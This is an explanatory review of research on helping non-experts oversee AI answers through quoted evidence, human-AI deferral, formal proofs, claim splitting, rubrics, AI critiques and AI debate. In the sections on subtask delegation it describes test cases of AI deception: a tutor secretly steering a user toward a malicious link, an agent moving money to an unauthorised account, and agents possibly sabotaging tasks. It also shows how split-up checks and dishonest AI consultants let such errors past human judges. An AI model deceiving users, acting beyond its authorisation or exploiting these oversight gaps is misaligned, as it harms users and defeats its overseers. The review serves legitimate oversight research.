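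The second experiment compared advice about content with advice about surface features. One fictional tool was described as searching the web for statements that contradicted the article, and the other as analysing features such as its authors, editing history and references. Of the 20 students who read about unfamiliar topics, 14 chose the second tool for their last article, which just missed statistical significance (p = .07). Their trust was two points higher after positive advice from this tool than after negative advice (5.85 versus 3.85), compared with a difference of 0.7 points for the first tool. The second tool may simply have sounded more advanced, because the instructions described it as a neural network.

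These students mentioned the advice in 30 of 100 explanations of their trust, and the article's content in only two. The advice had nothing to do with quality, so the experiments can't show whether accurate advice would help. But students who couldn't judge an article often accepted a verdict without any evidence for it, while those who knew the topic were less influenced.

### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

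Google DeepMind's study of fact-checking is the best test of what to show people instead. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. A program makes sure the quotations match the search results word for word.

The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the percentage of usable runs that gave that verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all the sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. When several recruits judged these 280 sentences without AI help, their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

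The researchers then tested which kind of AI help improved people's judgments of these difficult sentences. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group had no AI help but could search the web. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, which consisted of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score. The tenth saw two AI reports that argued for opposite verdicts, and did no better than the group without AI help.

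The table compares three of the groups. It gives the accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of majority verdicts.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

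The 45% is an estimate from the other figures. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did almost 15 points better than unaided raters when the AI was right but about 16 points worse when it was wrong, which erased most of the benefit. They relied too much on the AI, even though the screen warned them in several places that it could be misleading.

Showing the AI's confidence didn't stop people from over-relying on it. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw its confidence score still did significantly worse than unaided raters, whether they saw the score with the full output or with only a verdict. This happened even though the AI's confidence was low on every sentence it got wrong. In a follow-up, the researchers offered people double pay if they were right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. People may have wanted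 to be right but been unable to tell when the AI was wrong.

### Why evidence worked better

Search results with selected evidence were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters did better when the AI was right and showed no sign of doing worse when it was wrong. The AI gathered the evidence but gave no verdict, so raters had to compare the sentence with the quotations and decide for themselves. This makes a semantic check possible for someone who doesn't know the subject. A person who has never heard of sequential turbos can understand a quotation that says the small turbo comes first.

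The evidence may also have been useful when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues classified the AI as right or wrong by its final verdict, so a "wrong" report could contain a quotation that pointed to the correct answer. Readers would pay less attention to that quotation if they also saw a verdict and a fluent explanation.

Search results on their own didn't help. Raters who saw nothing else spent the most time on each sentence but were right only 68.7% of the time. The AI may have helped mainly by picking out the few quotations that mattered.

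The advantage of evidence is less certain (p = .023) than the over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts (p < .001). The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the result for evidence wouldn't pass a standard correction for making nine comparisons. Evidence also didn't do significantly better than most of the other kinds of help.

The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts would be more accurate than those who saw only evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But this would largely be because they agreed with the AI, and a developer could use the AI's verdicts directly without paying raters.

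The raters judged one sentence at a time, so this kind of evidence can't reveal omissions, such as the missing caveat in the twin-turbo reply.

### Sending people only the difficult sentences

Jain and colleagues got their best results by dividing the work between people and the AI. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the majority verdict of human raters for the other 280 sentences. The accuracy of the combination is:

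combined accuracy = (AI's share × AI's accuracy on its share) + (people's share × people's accuracy on theirs)

The AI judged 85.4% of the sentences and was right about 92.4% of the time on those. People judged the remaining 14.6% and, without AI help, were right 71.3% of the time:

(0.854 × 92.4%) + (0.146 × 71.3%) = 89.3%

Combining the AI's verdicts with people's was more accurate than using the AI alone (87.7%) or the majority verdict of people alone (80.6%). In a later round, the majority verdict of people who saw search results and evidence was 84.5% accurate on the difficult sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

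The combination works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people do better than the AI where it is unsure. It also left more than half of the AI's roughly 236 errors without human review, because the AI was confident about those sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the benefit, so it might work less well on new ones.

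Some of the later improvement probably came from practice. The 91.3% result came from a pool that included raters who had done the task before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. When the researchers repeated the comparison with more practised raters, the combination scored about the same with evidence (90.5%) as without AI help (90.3%). In that repeat, individual raters who saw the full output with a confidence score did worse on the difficult sentences than those without help (70.0% against 74.1%). Showing evidence may therefore help beginners most, and a developer would have to keep testing whether it still helps.

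The AI in the study was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked answers from late 2023 and early 2024. A current model would probably be right more often, so there would be fewer sentences where untrained people could improve its verdicts.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A person given good evidence still has to decide whether it supports the claim. In mathematics, a computer can do this instead. A person or an AI writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, regardless of how elegant or confident the proof sounds.

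On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to the newsletter Understanding AI in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for anyone to read. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop the language and its main mathematics library, certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, as described in their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result, including one of a shorter, 76,000-line version.

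For a proof like this, people mainly need to check that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, written ζ, which takes a complex number s and gives another. In ordinary notation, it is:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

A mistake in the statement or its definitions could make a valid proof worthless. If someone defined ζ wrongly, so that it never equalled zero, the statement would be true because there would be no cases to check, but we would learn nothing about prime numbers from it. People also have to check that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove, and Lean can list the basic assumptions it depends on.

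Checking the statement still takes domain expertise, but much less than reading the proof does. A mathematician can examine a short statement and its definitions whether the proof has a hundred lines or 17 million. A non-expert can run the program and see that it accepts the proof, but has to rely on mathematicians to say what has been proved.

Few subjects allow this, because both the claim and the rules for proving it have to be exact. It can work for software if someone can specify precisely what a program should do. For the twin-turbo reply, a computer could check a formal argument that the small turbo comes first, but someone who knows engines would have to confirm the argument's premises about how engines behave. The reply's advice that a twin-turbo is "clearly the better choice" for everyday driving is even harder to formalise, because it depends on the driver's budget and what they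 want from a car.

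## Does splitting an answer into smaller questions help?

Someone who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge small parts of it. Few readers could say whether the twin-turbo reply is right, but most could look up whether turbochargers run on exhaust gas. Decomposition relies on this ability, since a person or an AI splits the answer into parts, someone checks each part, and someone combines the results into an overall verdict.

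The table lists the reply's claims one by one, with what a careful non-expert could find about each by searching the web and opening the cited report.

| Claim | What the reader could find |
|---|---|
| 1. A twin-turbo engine has two turbochargers | True |
| 2. Turbochargers use exhaust gas to force extra air into the cylinders | True |
| 3. The larger turbo works below 2,500 revolutions per minute | False, because the smaller one comes first |
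| 4. The smaller turbo takes over above that speed | False, for the same reason |
| 5. The handover between turbos shortens the delay that drivers notice | True of engines in which the smaller turbo comes first |
| 6. A Norvane Institute report found that twin-turbos use 15% less fuel than single-turbos | Unsupported, because the report compared something else |
| 7. A twin-turbo is the better choice for everyday driving | No single fact settles this |

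The list makes the reader stop at claims they might have skimmed and gives them something specific to search for. It exposes the unsupported citation and would also expose a false detail, such as a handover at 7,500 revolutions per minute.

Splitting the answer hides other errors. The missing caveat about engines with two equal turbos isn't on the list, so nobody checks for it. Claim 5 looks true on its own, but the reply was describing a handover from the large turbo to the small one, which wouldn't shorten the delay. Even the reversed order is visible only because of how the second sentence was split. If it had been split into "one turbo works at low speeds" and "the other takes over at high speeds", both claims would be true and a checker would miss the error.

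### Checking each claim against a source

In 2023, Min and colleagues automated this kind of list with FActScore, which splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing a single piece of information, and checks each one against a knowledge source. The score is the share of facts that the source supports, known as precision. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), FActScore's way of extracting facts suits only biographies.

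SAFE, introduced by Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses web searches instead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes it as a four-step process. A language model splits the text into facts and rewrites each one to make sense alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the larger turbo". The model then drops irrelevant facts, searches for evidence on the remaining facts, and judges whether the results support them.

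Precision has an obvious weakness, which *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) points out: a model could raise its score by repeating one correct fact. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision with a measure of how much the answer says:

recall = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported facts that researchers want from a good answer. The twin-turbo reply makes six factual claims, and three of them pass when checked alone, so its precision is 50%. If K is 6, its recall and F1@K are also 50%. If the chatbot adds three true sentences about exhaust gas, precision rises to 67%, recall to 100% and F1@K to 80%, although the turbos are still in the wrong order and the caveat is still missing. The formula counts facts regardless of whether the reader needed them. VeriFact, a later method described in *Atomic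 and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), compares the answer with a set of reference facts so that omissions count, but someone has to know which facts belong in the set.

Most newer methods are meant to choose better claims or check them faster. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked and uses the surrounding sentences as context. VeriFastScore, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact saves time by searching for evidence only on claims where the model has low confidence, so a wrong judgment made with high confidence may never be checked against evidence. *DeepFact* (2026) gives one verdict per sentence instead of splitting sentences, which should preserve relations within a sentence.

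### What splitting costs the checker

Splitting helps AI checkers most when a sentence contains several facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that its own splitting method raised accuracy from 54% to 80% on dense scientific claims, but by only 0.2 percentage points on claims that already contained a single fact. A FActScore-style split reached 75% on the scientific claims but did slightly worse than no split on a set of health claims. This was partly because it dropped qualifiers, turning a report of what people "said they thought" into a statement of what they believe. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker.

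Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the clearest evidence that splitting an answer can hide wrong relations between its facts, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 true summaries of books and television episodes, had a language model divide each into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write them up as a smooth story in the new order. In one example, a man's violence leads to a break-up, after which the woman goes out with someone else. The false version contains only real events, but it shifts the blame by putting the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

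FActScore gave the true summary a higher score than the false one about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, got 64% right when it judged each summary whole. That is still poor, and the researchers designed these falsehoods to exploit the weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how often they appear in ordinary AI answers. The researchers' own method checks the order of events as well as the events themselves. It did better than the other splitting methods because the researchers already knew which relation to check.

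### Borrowing an expert's questions

A rubric, or list of scoring criteria, starts from what a good answer should contain instead of what this answer happens to say. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to develop its 5,000 health conversations and the criteria for judging replies. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, a language model decides separately whether a reply meets each one. The score for a conversation is:

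score = points from all criteria the reply meets ÷ total of the positive points available

A mechanic could write a rubric like this for the twin-turbo question:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the smaller turbo comes first when the turbos work in sequence | +8 | No |
| Mentions that many twin-turbo engines have two equal turbos side by side | +5 | No |
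| Explains what a turbocharger does | +3 | Yes |
| Recommends a twin-turbo without mentioning the cost of repairs | −4 | Yes |

The reply earns 3 − 4 = −1 of a possible 16 points, or about −6%. Because the mechanic's criteria specify what to check, someone who knows nothing about engines could mark all four just by reading the reply, and would catch both the reversed order and the omission.

This works only if the criterion contains that knowledge. A general criterion against harmful diets, for example, does not. According to *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a common fault in medical rubrics is a criterion like this one, which requires a factual check but doesn't supply the facts or a way to find them. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), clinicians guarded against this by linking every criterion that makes a medical claim to at least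 one source. They also reworded overlapping criteria so that no claim counted twice.

A rubric covers only what its author foresaw. The mechanic didn't think of fuel, so the reply loses no points for misusing the Norvane report. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this weakness by planting errors in medical answers. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least well, even when the clinicians unanimously considered them errors. More specific criteria and criteria aimed at known types of error both helped, but someone had to anticipate the error first. Checking answers against outside evidence caught some of the errors that the rubrics missed, but it also flagged many of the original answers, so that result is hard to interpret.

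Claim checking and rubrics therefore miss different problems. A claim list covers whatever the answer says, including things no expert expected, while a rubric can cover what the answer should have said. A grader would need both methods to catch the omission and the bad citation in the twin-turbo reply.

### Applying expert criteria to explanations

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches to test whether AI explanations rely on what experts look for. It covered seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each task, an AI model surveyed the literature and drafted criteria, and one expert corrected them. One criterion for sepsis was that being over 65 raises the risk.

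GPT-4o then splits an explanation into atomic claims and filters out any that are speculative, irrelevant or unsupported by the patient's data. It matches each remaining claim to the closest criterion and scores it 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none. The claim "At risk because they are 72" would score 1. Filtered claims get 0, and the explanation's score is the average across all its claims.

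The four AI models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.73, depending on the task and the prompt. Telling a model to break its task into subquestions raised the score over a plain prompt in only 10 of 28 comparisons. The scores had little overall relation to whether the models' predictions were right, so they shouldn't be treated as a measure of accuracy. The scoring can also be generous. In the paper's example, "at risk because they are 37" may earn half a point because it mentions age, although the criterion gives no reason to think 37 is a dangerous age.

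Six doctoral students in machine learning checked a sample of the results, which is the closest the study came to having non-experts apply expert criteria. On average they rated 92% of the matches as accurate, but they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). The experts also mostly approved of the labels, though less so in medicine, where splitting a statement about several symptoms sometimes turned a full match into a partial one. A combination of symptoms may matter to a doctor even if each symptom means little when listed alone.

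### Giving people only the difficult parts

None of this shows that splitting helps people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long stories, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. About 420 people recruited online answered without the researchers' AI help. They could search the web and use AI tools, but not rely on them exclusively. The researchers' AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model by current standards.

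The researchers then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, subtask delegation, the AI split each question into about nine subtasks on average and answered them itself. It asked people for help when its confidence in a subtask answer was below 80%, which was the case for about a fifth of them. The AI then combined all the subtask answers into a final one.

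The researchers also combined people's answers with the AI's, using confidence to decide which to accept. The table gives results for majority votes on the test questions, excluding those from one source that the AI almost always answered correctly. For each combination, it shows the result from the best of three decision rules.

| Who answered | All 952 test questions | The 122 low-confidence questions |
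|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| People who saw the AI's two best answers | Not tested | 38.5% |
| Subtask delegation | Not tested | 29.5% |
| AI combined with people alone | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| AI combined with people who saw two answers | 69.3% | 41.0% |
| AI combined with subtask delegation | 69.2% | 39.7% |

The combinations barely improved on the AI across all the questions, and the study was far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points. There was little room for improvement, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the low-confidence questions, the best combination beat the AI by five questions out of 122, which could also be chance. According to the paper's introduction, both kinds of help made people more accurate on these questions, but in its results, delegation made them less accurate.

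Seeing two answers raised individual accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9% when the AI was right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong, and the second increase wasn't statistically significant. Delegation didn't produce this imbalance. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because people answered the subtasks without seeing the AI's answers, but elsewhere they describe a screen that displayed those answers, so the explanation is doubtful.

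### How a question can disappear

Delegation's poor overall result comes entirely from questions about deception. Delegation got all 17 of them wrong, while people alone got 9 right and the AI alone got 14. On the other 105 questions, delegation was right 36 times and people alone 34 times.

In one deception question, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another question, an AI agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks dealt with matters such as spreadsheet columns. People were supposed to judge whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, but none of the subtasks covered that, so doing them carefully couldn't have fixed the final answer.

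Delegation did better on questions that combined several facts, each of which people could look up. On 20 such questions it was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. It also raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5% on 16 questions about long stories, but the AI handled nearly all of those subtasks and scored 62.5% alone, so people may have contributed almost nothing. On 12 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Many of these questions require weighing several pieces of specialist evidence together. On some, the AI was at least 90% confident in every subtask, asked for no help and was wrong. The pattern is more informative than the exact percentages because each group has so few questions.

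### When the AI also fills in the answers

In a follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the deception problem. They told the AI to state the overall goal before splitting the task and to explain how each subtask served it. People could edit the answers it filled in, and they reviewed the final response. Another group saw up to three candidate answers in random order. The study collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of them about unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour.

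The table compares the most common answer among three people with and without help. "AI wrong" means the model answered wrongly when working alone.

| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtask delegation with Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

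Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and Gemini about 63.4%. With delegation, people slightly outperformed Gemini but corrected far fewer of its errors than people without help did. That matters because people and the AI initially made different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to trust the unaided people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tried 260 ways of setting up that choice, but even with the best rule for each, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using the source that was better overall.

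The new instructions may have kept the focus on the real question. On a set of 106 transcripts in which an AI agent might be sabotaging a task, delegation scored 71.7%, compared with about 61% for people alone. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so people may mostly have been accepting its answers. On a large set of questions about cultural knowledge, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions.

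One case shows how subquestions can steer raters. A user worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art, and raters compared two AI replies. Reply A engaged with the worry and ended with a question, while Reply B opened with generic reassurance. The original user had preferred A, and so did all three raters who worked without help. Gemini chose B. It wrote subquestions, such as which reply gave "more empathetic and detailed validation" and which was better overall, and filled in B for both, so the steps repeated its own opinion. All three raters who saw these subquestions chose B, although they spent one to six minutes on the task, longer than most of the unaided raters.

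"Wrong" here means only that Gemini disagreed with the original user, and the raters couldn't see the earlier conversation that might have explained the user's choice. Shi and colleagues also picked the case from those where help had changed answers most, so it isn't typical. They didn't randomly assign people to the different kinds of help, so the table's results could partly reflect who took part, though the drop in corrected errors is large and appears with both kinds of help.

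### Who writes the parts, and who puts them together?

The choice of subquestions can determine the verdict before anyone answers them. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced evaluators compare answers to 100 requests, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by an AI. Even they struggled with poor AI-written rubrics, and the paper concludes that rubric quality mattered more than the ability of the person or model applying it. Two evaluators are a small sample, but the streaming case supports the same conclusion. When an AI splits its own answer into subquestions, they are likely to cover what it has already considered.

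AI models can write good subquestions when the original question lists the conditions an answer must meet. *FineVerify* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to split questions like this, and human reviewers found all 30 sampled splits faithful. They also checked 118 of its verdicts on whether a candidate answer met a condition, and agreed with 114. The question "Is this assistant deceiving someone?" lists no conditions, so whoever writes the subquestions has to know what deception looks like.

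The parts also have to be checkable separately. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, people had to identify a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed musician of a certain kind and 60 years after an unnamed film producer. Each possible producer led to a different director. Gemini filled in some names and left others blank. Three raters worked from three different names and reached three different wrong directors, although Gemini's final answer was right. Splitting gave them more chances to make mistakes, because an error in one step carried into the next. Jain and colleagues' raters, by contrast, could compare a sentence with the quoted evidence without having to answer another question first.

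Whoever combines the parts has to decide how much each one matters. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes a strict rule that accepts the whole only if every part is true. Under this rule, if a non-expert judges each claim correctly 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes, an answer with six true claims would pass only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). With averaging, one mistaken judgment doesn't sink the whole answer, but five trivial truths can outweigh one dangerous error. *ClinConsensus* (2026) gives every item on its medical checklists equal weight and acknowledges that this doesn't capture how serious an error is. HealthBench's points do reflect seriousness, because physicians set them in advance.

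Non-experts can therefore check answers best when an expert has written the questions and set the weights, so that they only have to compare each criterion with the answer. This takes expert time, but a mechanic who writes one good question about the order of the turbos can use it to check every chatbot's reply. The expert would still need to read some complete replies to find errors that the questions don't cover.

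## Do AI critiques and debates help non-experts judge content?

A mechanic who asks about the order of the turbos shows a non-expert where to look. When no mechanic is available, another AI could do the same by criticising the answer. Suppose it objects that the smaller turbo should come first because it needs less exhaust gas to spin up. Deciding whether this objection is right is often easier for the reader than finding the error in the twin-turbo reply unaided, but the objection also comes from an AI and may be wrong.

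### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary places a story about a king in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" reports an experiment in which paid raters listed as many flaws in a summary as they could find. Some raters also saw up to eight AI-written critiques, which they could adopt or ignore. Writers had deliberately put a hard-to-spot flaw in some of the summaries. Raters found this flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. Across all the summaries, the critiques led raters to list about 50% more flaws.

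Some of these "flaws" were false alarms. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the listed flaws valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. Because raters with help listed more flaws, they made about 0.4 mistaken objections per summary, compared with about 0.2 without help. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and many were omissions, which people rarely notice unaided. Raters could confirm any of them by reading the original text, so the experiment shows that critiques help people who might not look for an error, but not that they help people who couldn't recognise one.

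OpenAI later trained AI models to critique computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that people preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and that the AI caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The AI also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Someone who can't read code would struggle to filter out these false alarms.

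False alarms do more harm as answers improve. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 90% of its objections are justified. If 4% are wrong, it will object to an average of 3.6 wrong answers and 9.6 right ones out of every 100, so 27% of its objections are justified. A reader who believed them all would reject almost three right answers for every wrong one.

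### When people know that the AI is usually right

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., AAAI 2026) tested a different kind of help with 106 British freelancers. They received 48 questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and knew that such answers were right most of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

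The guidance didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it were right 74% of the time. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers, which would also have saved each of them about 16 hours of research.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in its right answers more. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had seen "no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer". Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but only if the search would probably have exposed an error. If an AI is right 75% of the time and a search exposes one in five of its wrong answers, finding nothing should raise confidence only from 75% to 79%.

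The guidance was poor, which may explain much of the result. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A better model might write better guidance, but it would also be right more often, so people would have to be better at spotting its errors to do better than by simply trusting it.

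Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people using an unreliable assistant did better than either did alone. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and trusted the assistant on the rest, which would raise their scores without anyone checking the assistant's arguments. But harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations, and the pattern didn't appear for questions about a story.

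### A novice with two experts

A single AI may leave out whatever counts against its answer, so researchers have also tried giving people arguments from both sides. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman discussed the human version of this situation, in which a novice has to decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe.

Goldman distinguished between statements that only specialists can assess and statements that anyone can assess. A novice who can't assess an argument's premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other ignores several. Goldman accepted that this could be evidence of who is right but doubted that it was strong. Quick, smooth replies may come from practice in arguing, and a novice may be unable to tell whether a reply answers the objection.

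He thought novices could also consider whether other experts agree, what credentials and biases the two experts have, and how often each has been right before. An expert's record may be the best guide, because novices can sometimes check it themselves. For example, people who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still see whether it happens at the predicted time.

A debate between two AIs removes most of this other evidence. The debaters are usually copies of the same model, with the same record, reputation and incentive to win, so the judge has to rely on their arguments, which is the evidence Goldman doubted.

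### How an AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. They were more optimistic than Goldman because they expected a lie to be harder to defend than to refute. A typical debate goes like this:

1. Two equally capable AIs receive a question with two possible answers, and each has to defend one of them.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
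3. They read each other's arguments and respond, usually for a few rounds. In some versions, the judge can ask questions.
4. The judge, who knows less than the debaters, decides which answer is right.
5. If developers use the debate for training, they reward the AI that convinced the judge.

In a debate about twin turbos, one AI might argue that the large turbo starts working first because it moves more air. Its opponent could reply that a large turbo needs a lot of exhaust gas, and an engine at low speed produces little. The first AI then has to deny this or explain it away, which gives the opponent another claim to attack. If lies are usually this hard to defend, an AI trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth.

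This depends on the judge understanding the rebuttal. A false argument might also be too long and complicated for the honest debater to show the judge where it goes wrong.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. They make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right on 50% of questions.

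### Debates about a hidden story

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write a convincing argument for a right answer and another for a wrong one. These arguments didn't help people who hadn't read the whole text answer correctly. The team then added a round of counter-arguments, but *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports that people still did about as well without any arguments.

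Longer debates with reliable quotations worked better. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, mostly from New York University's debating team, to take turns as debaters and judges. Debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't see, and they could include short quotations from it. The website highlighted these quotations to show the judge that they were word for word. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

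*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and another AI chose the most persuasive. A program marked every quotation as verified or unverified, and judges were told to trust only the verified ones.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
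|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI | 76% | 54% |

In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time, and the AI judge was right 48% of the time. The researchers trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with others and explained their verdicts best, so the human judges weren't typical readers.

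Debate may have brought no gain with GPT-4 because the model argued badly. It used less than half as many quotations as the human debaters and often repeated them. It was also bad at misleading judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended a right one. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

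This suggests that as AI gets better at arguing, consultancy becomes more dangerous and debate becomes more useful. Khan and colleagues likewise found that more persuasive AIs led judges to the right answer more often in debates and less often in consultancies. This is the best support for Irving, Christiano and Amodei's claim, at least for questions that a few quotations can help to settle.

Michael and colleagues also measured whether judges knew how much to trust their verdicts. Judges stated how likely they thought each answer was, and received this score:

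score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who assigns 90% probability to the right answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25, and one who assigns it only 5% scores below −4. A judge who doesn't know and says 50% at the start scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people, so by this measure the consultants' arguments left judges worse off on average than saying 50% at the start.

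### What a verified quotation changes

Verified quotations let a non-expert check part of the content, as did the evidence that Jain and colleagues showed their raters. Suppose the AIs in the twin-turbo debate can quote from the engine's service manual, and one quotes the sentence "Below 2,500 revolutions per minute, only the small turbocharger operates." A reader who knows nothing about engines can see which answer the quotation supports.

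The judge still has to decide whether the manual is reliable and whether the sentence means what it seems to mean. The next page might limit the sentence to diesel models. In a debate, the opposing AI has read the same manual and has a reason to quote that page, but a dishonest consultant would leave it out. In Michael and colleagues' study, 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts after human consultancies happened at least partly because a dishonest consultant did not give the judge the key evidence. Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates (5.8% against 3.5%), so having an opponent mattered more than the amount quoted.

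The judges in these experiments hadn't read the story, but they could understand any sentence from it. A patient, however, may not understand a verified quotation from a surgery textbook. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text too. Some of the gain may therefore come from the debaters finding the right passage rather than from the judge evaluating arguments better.

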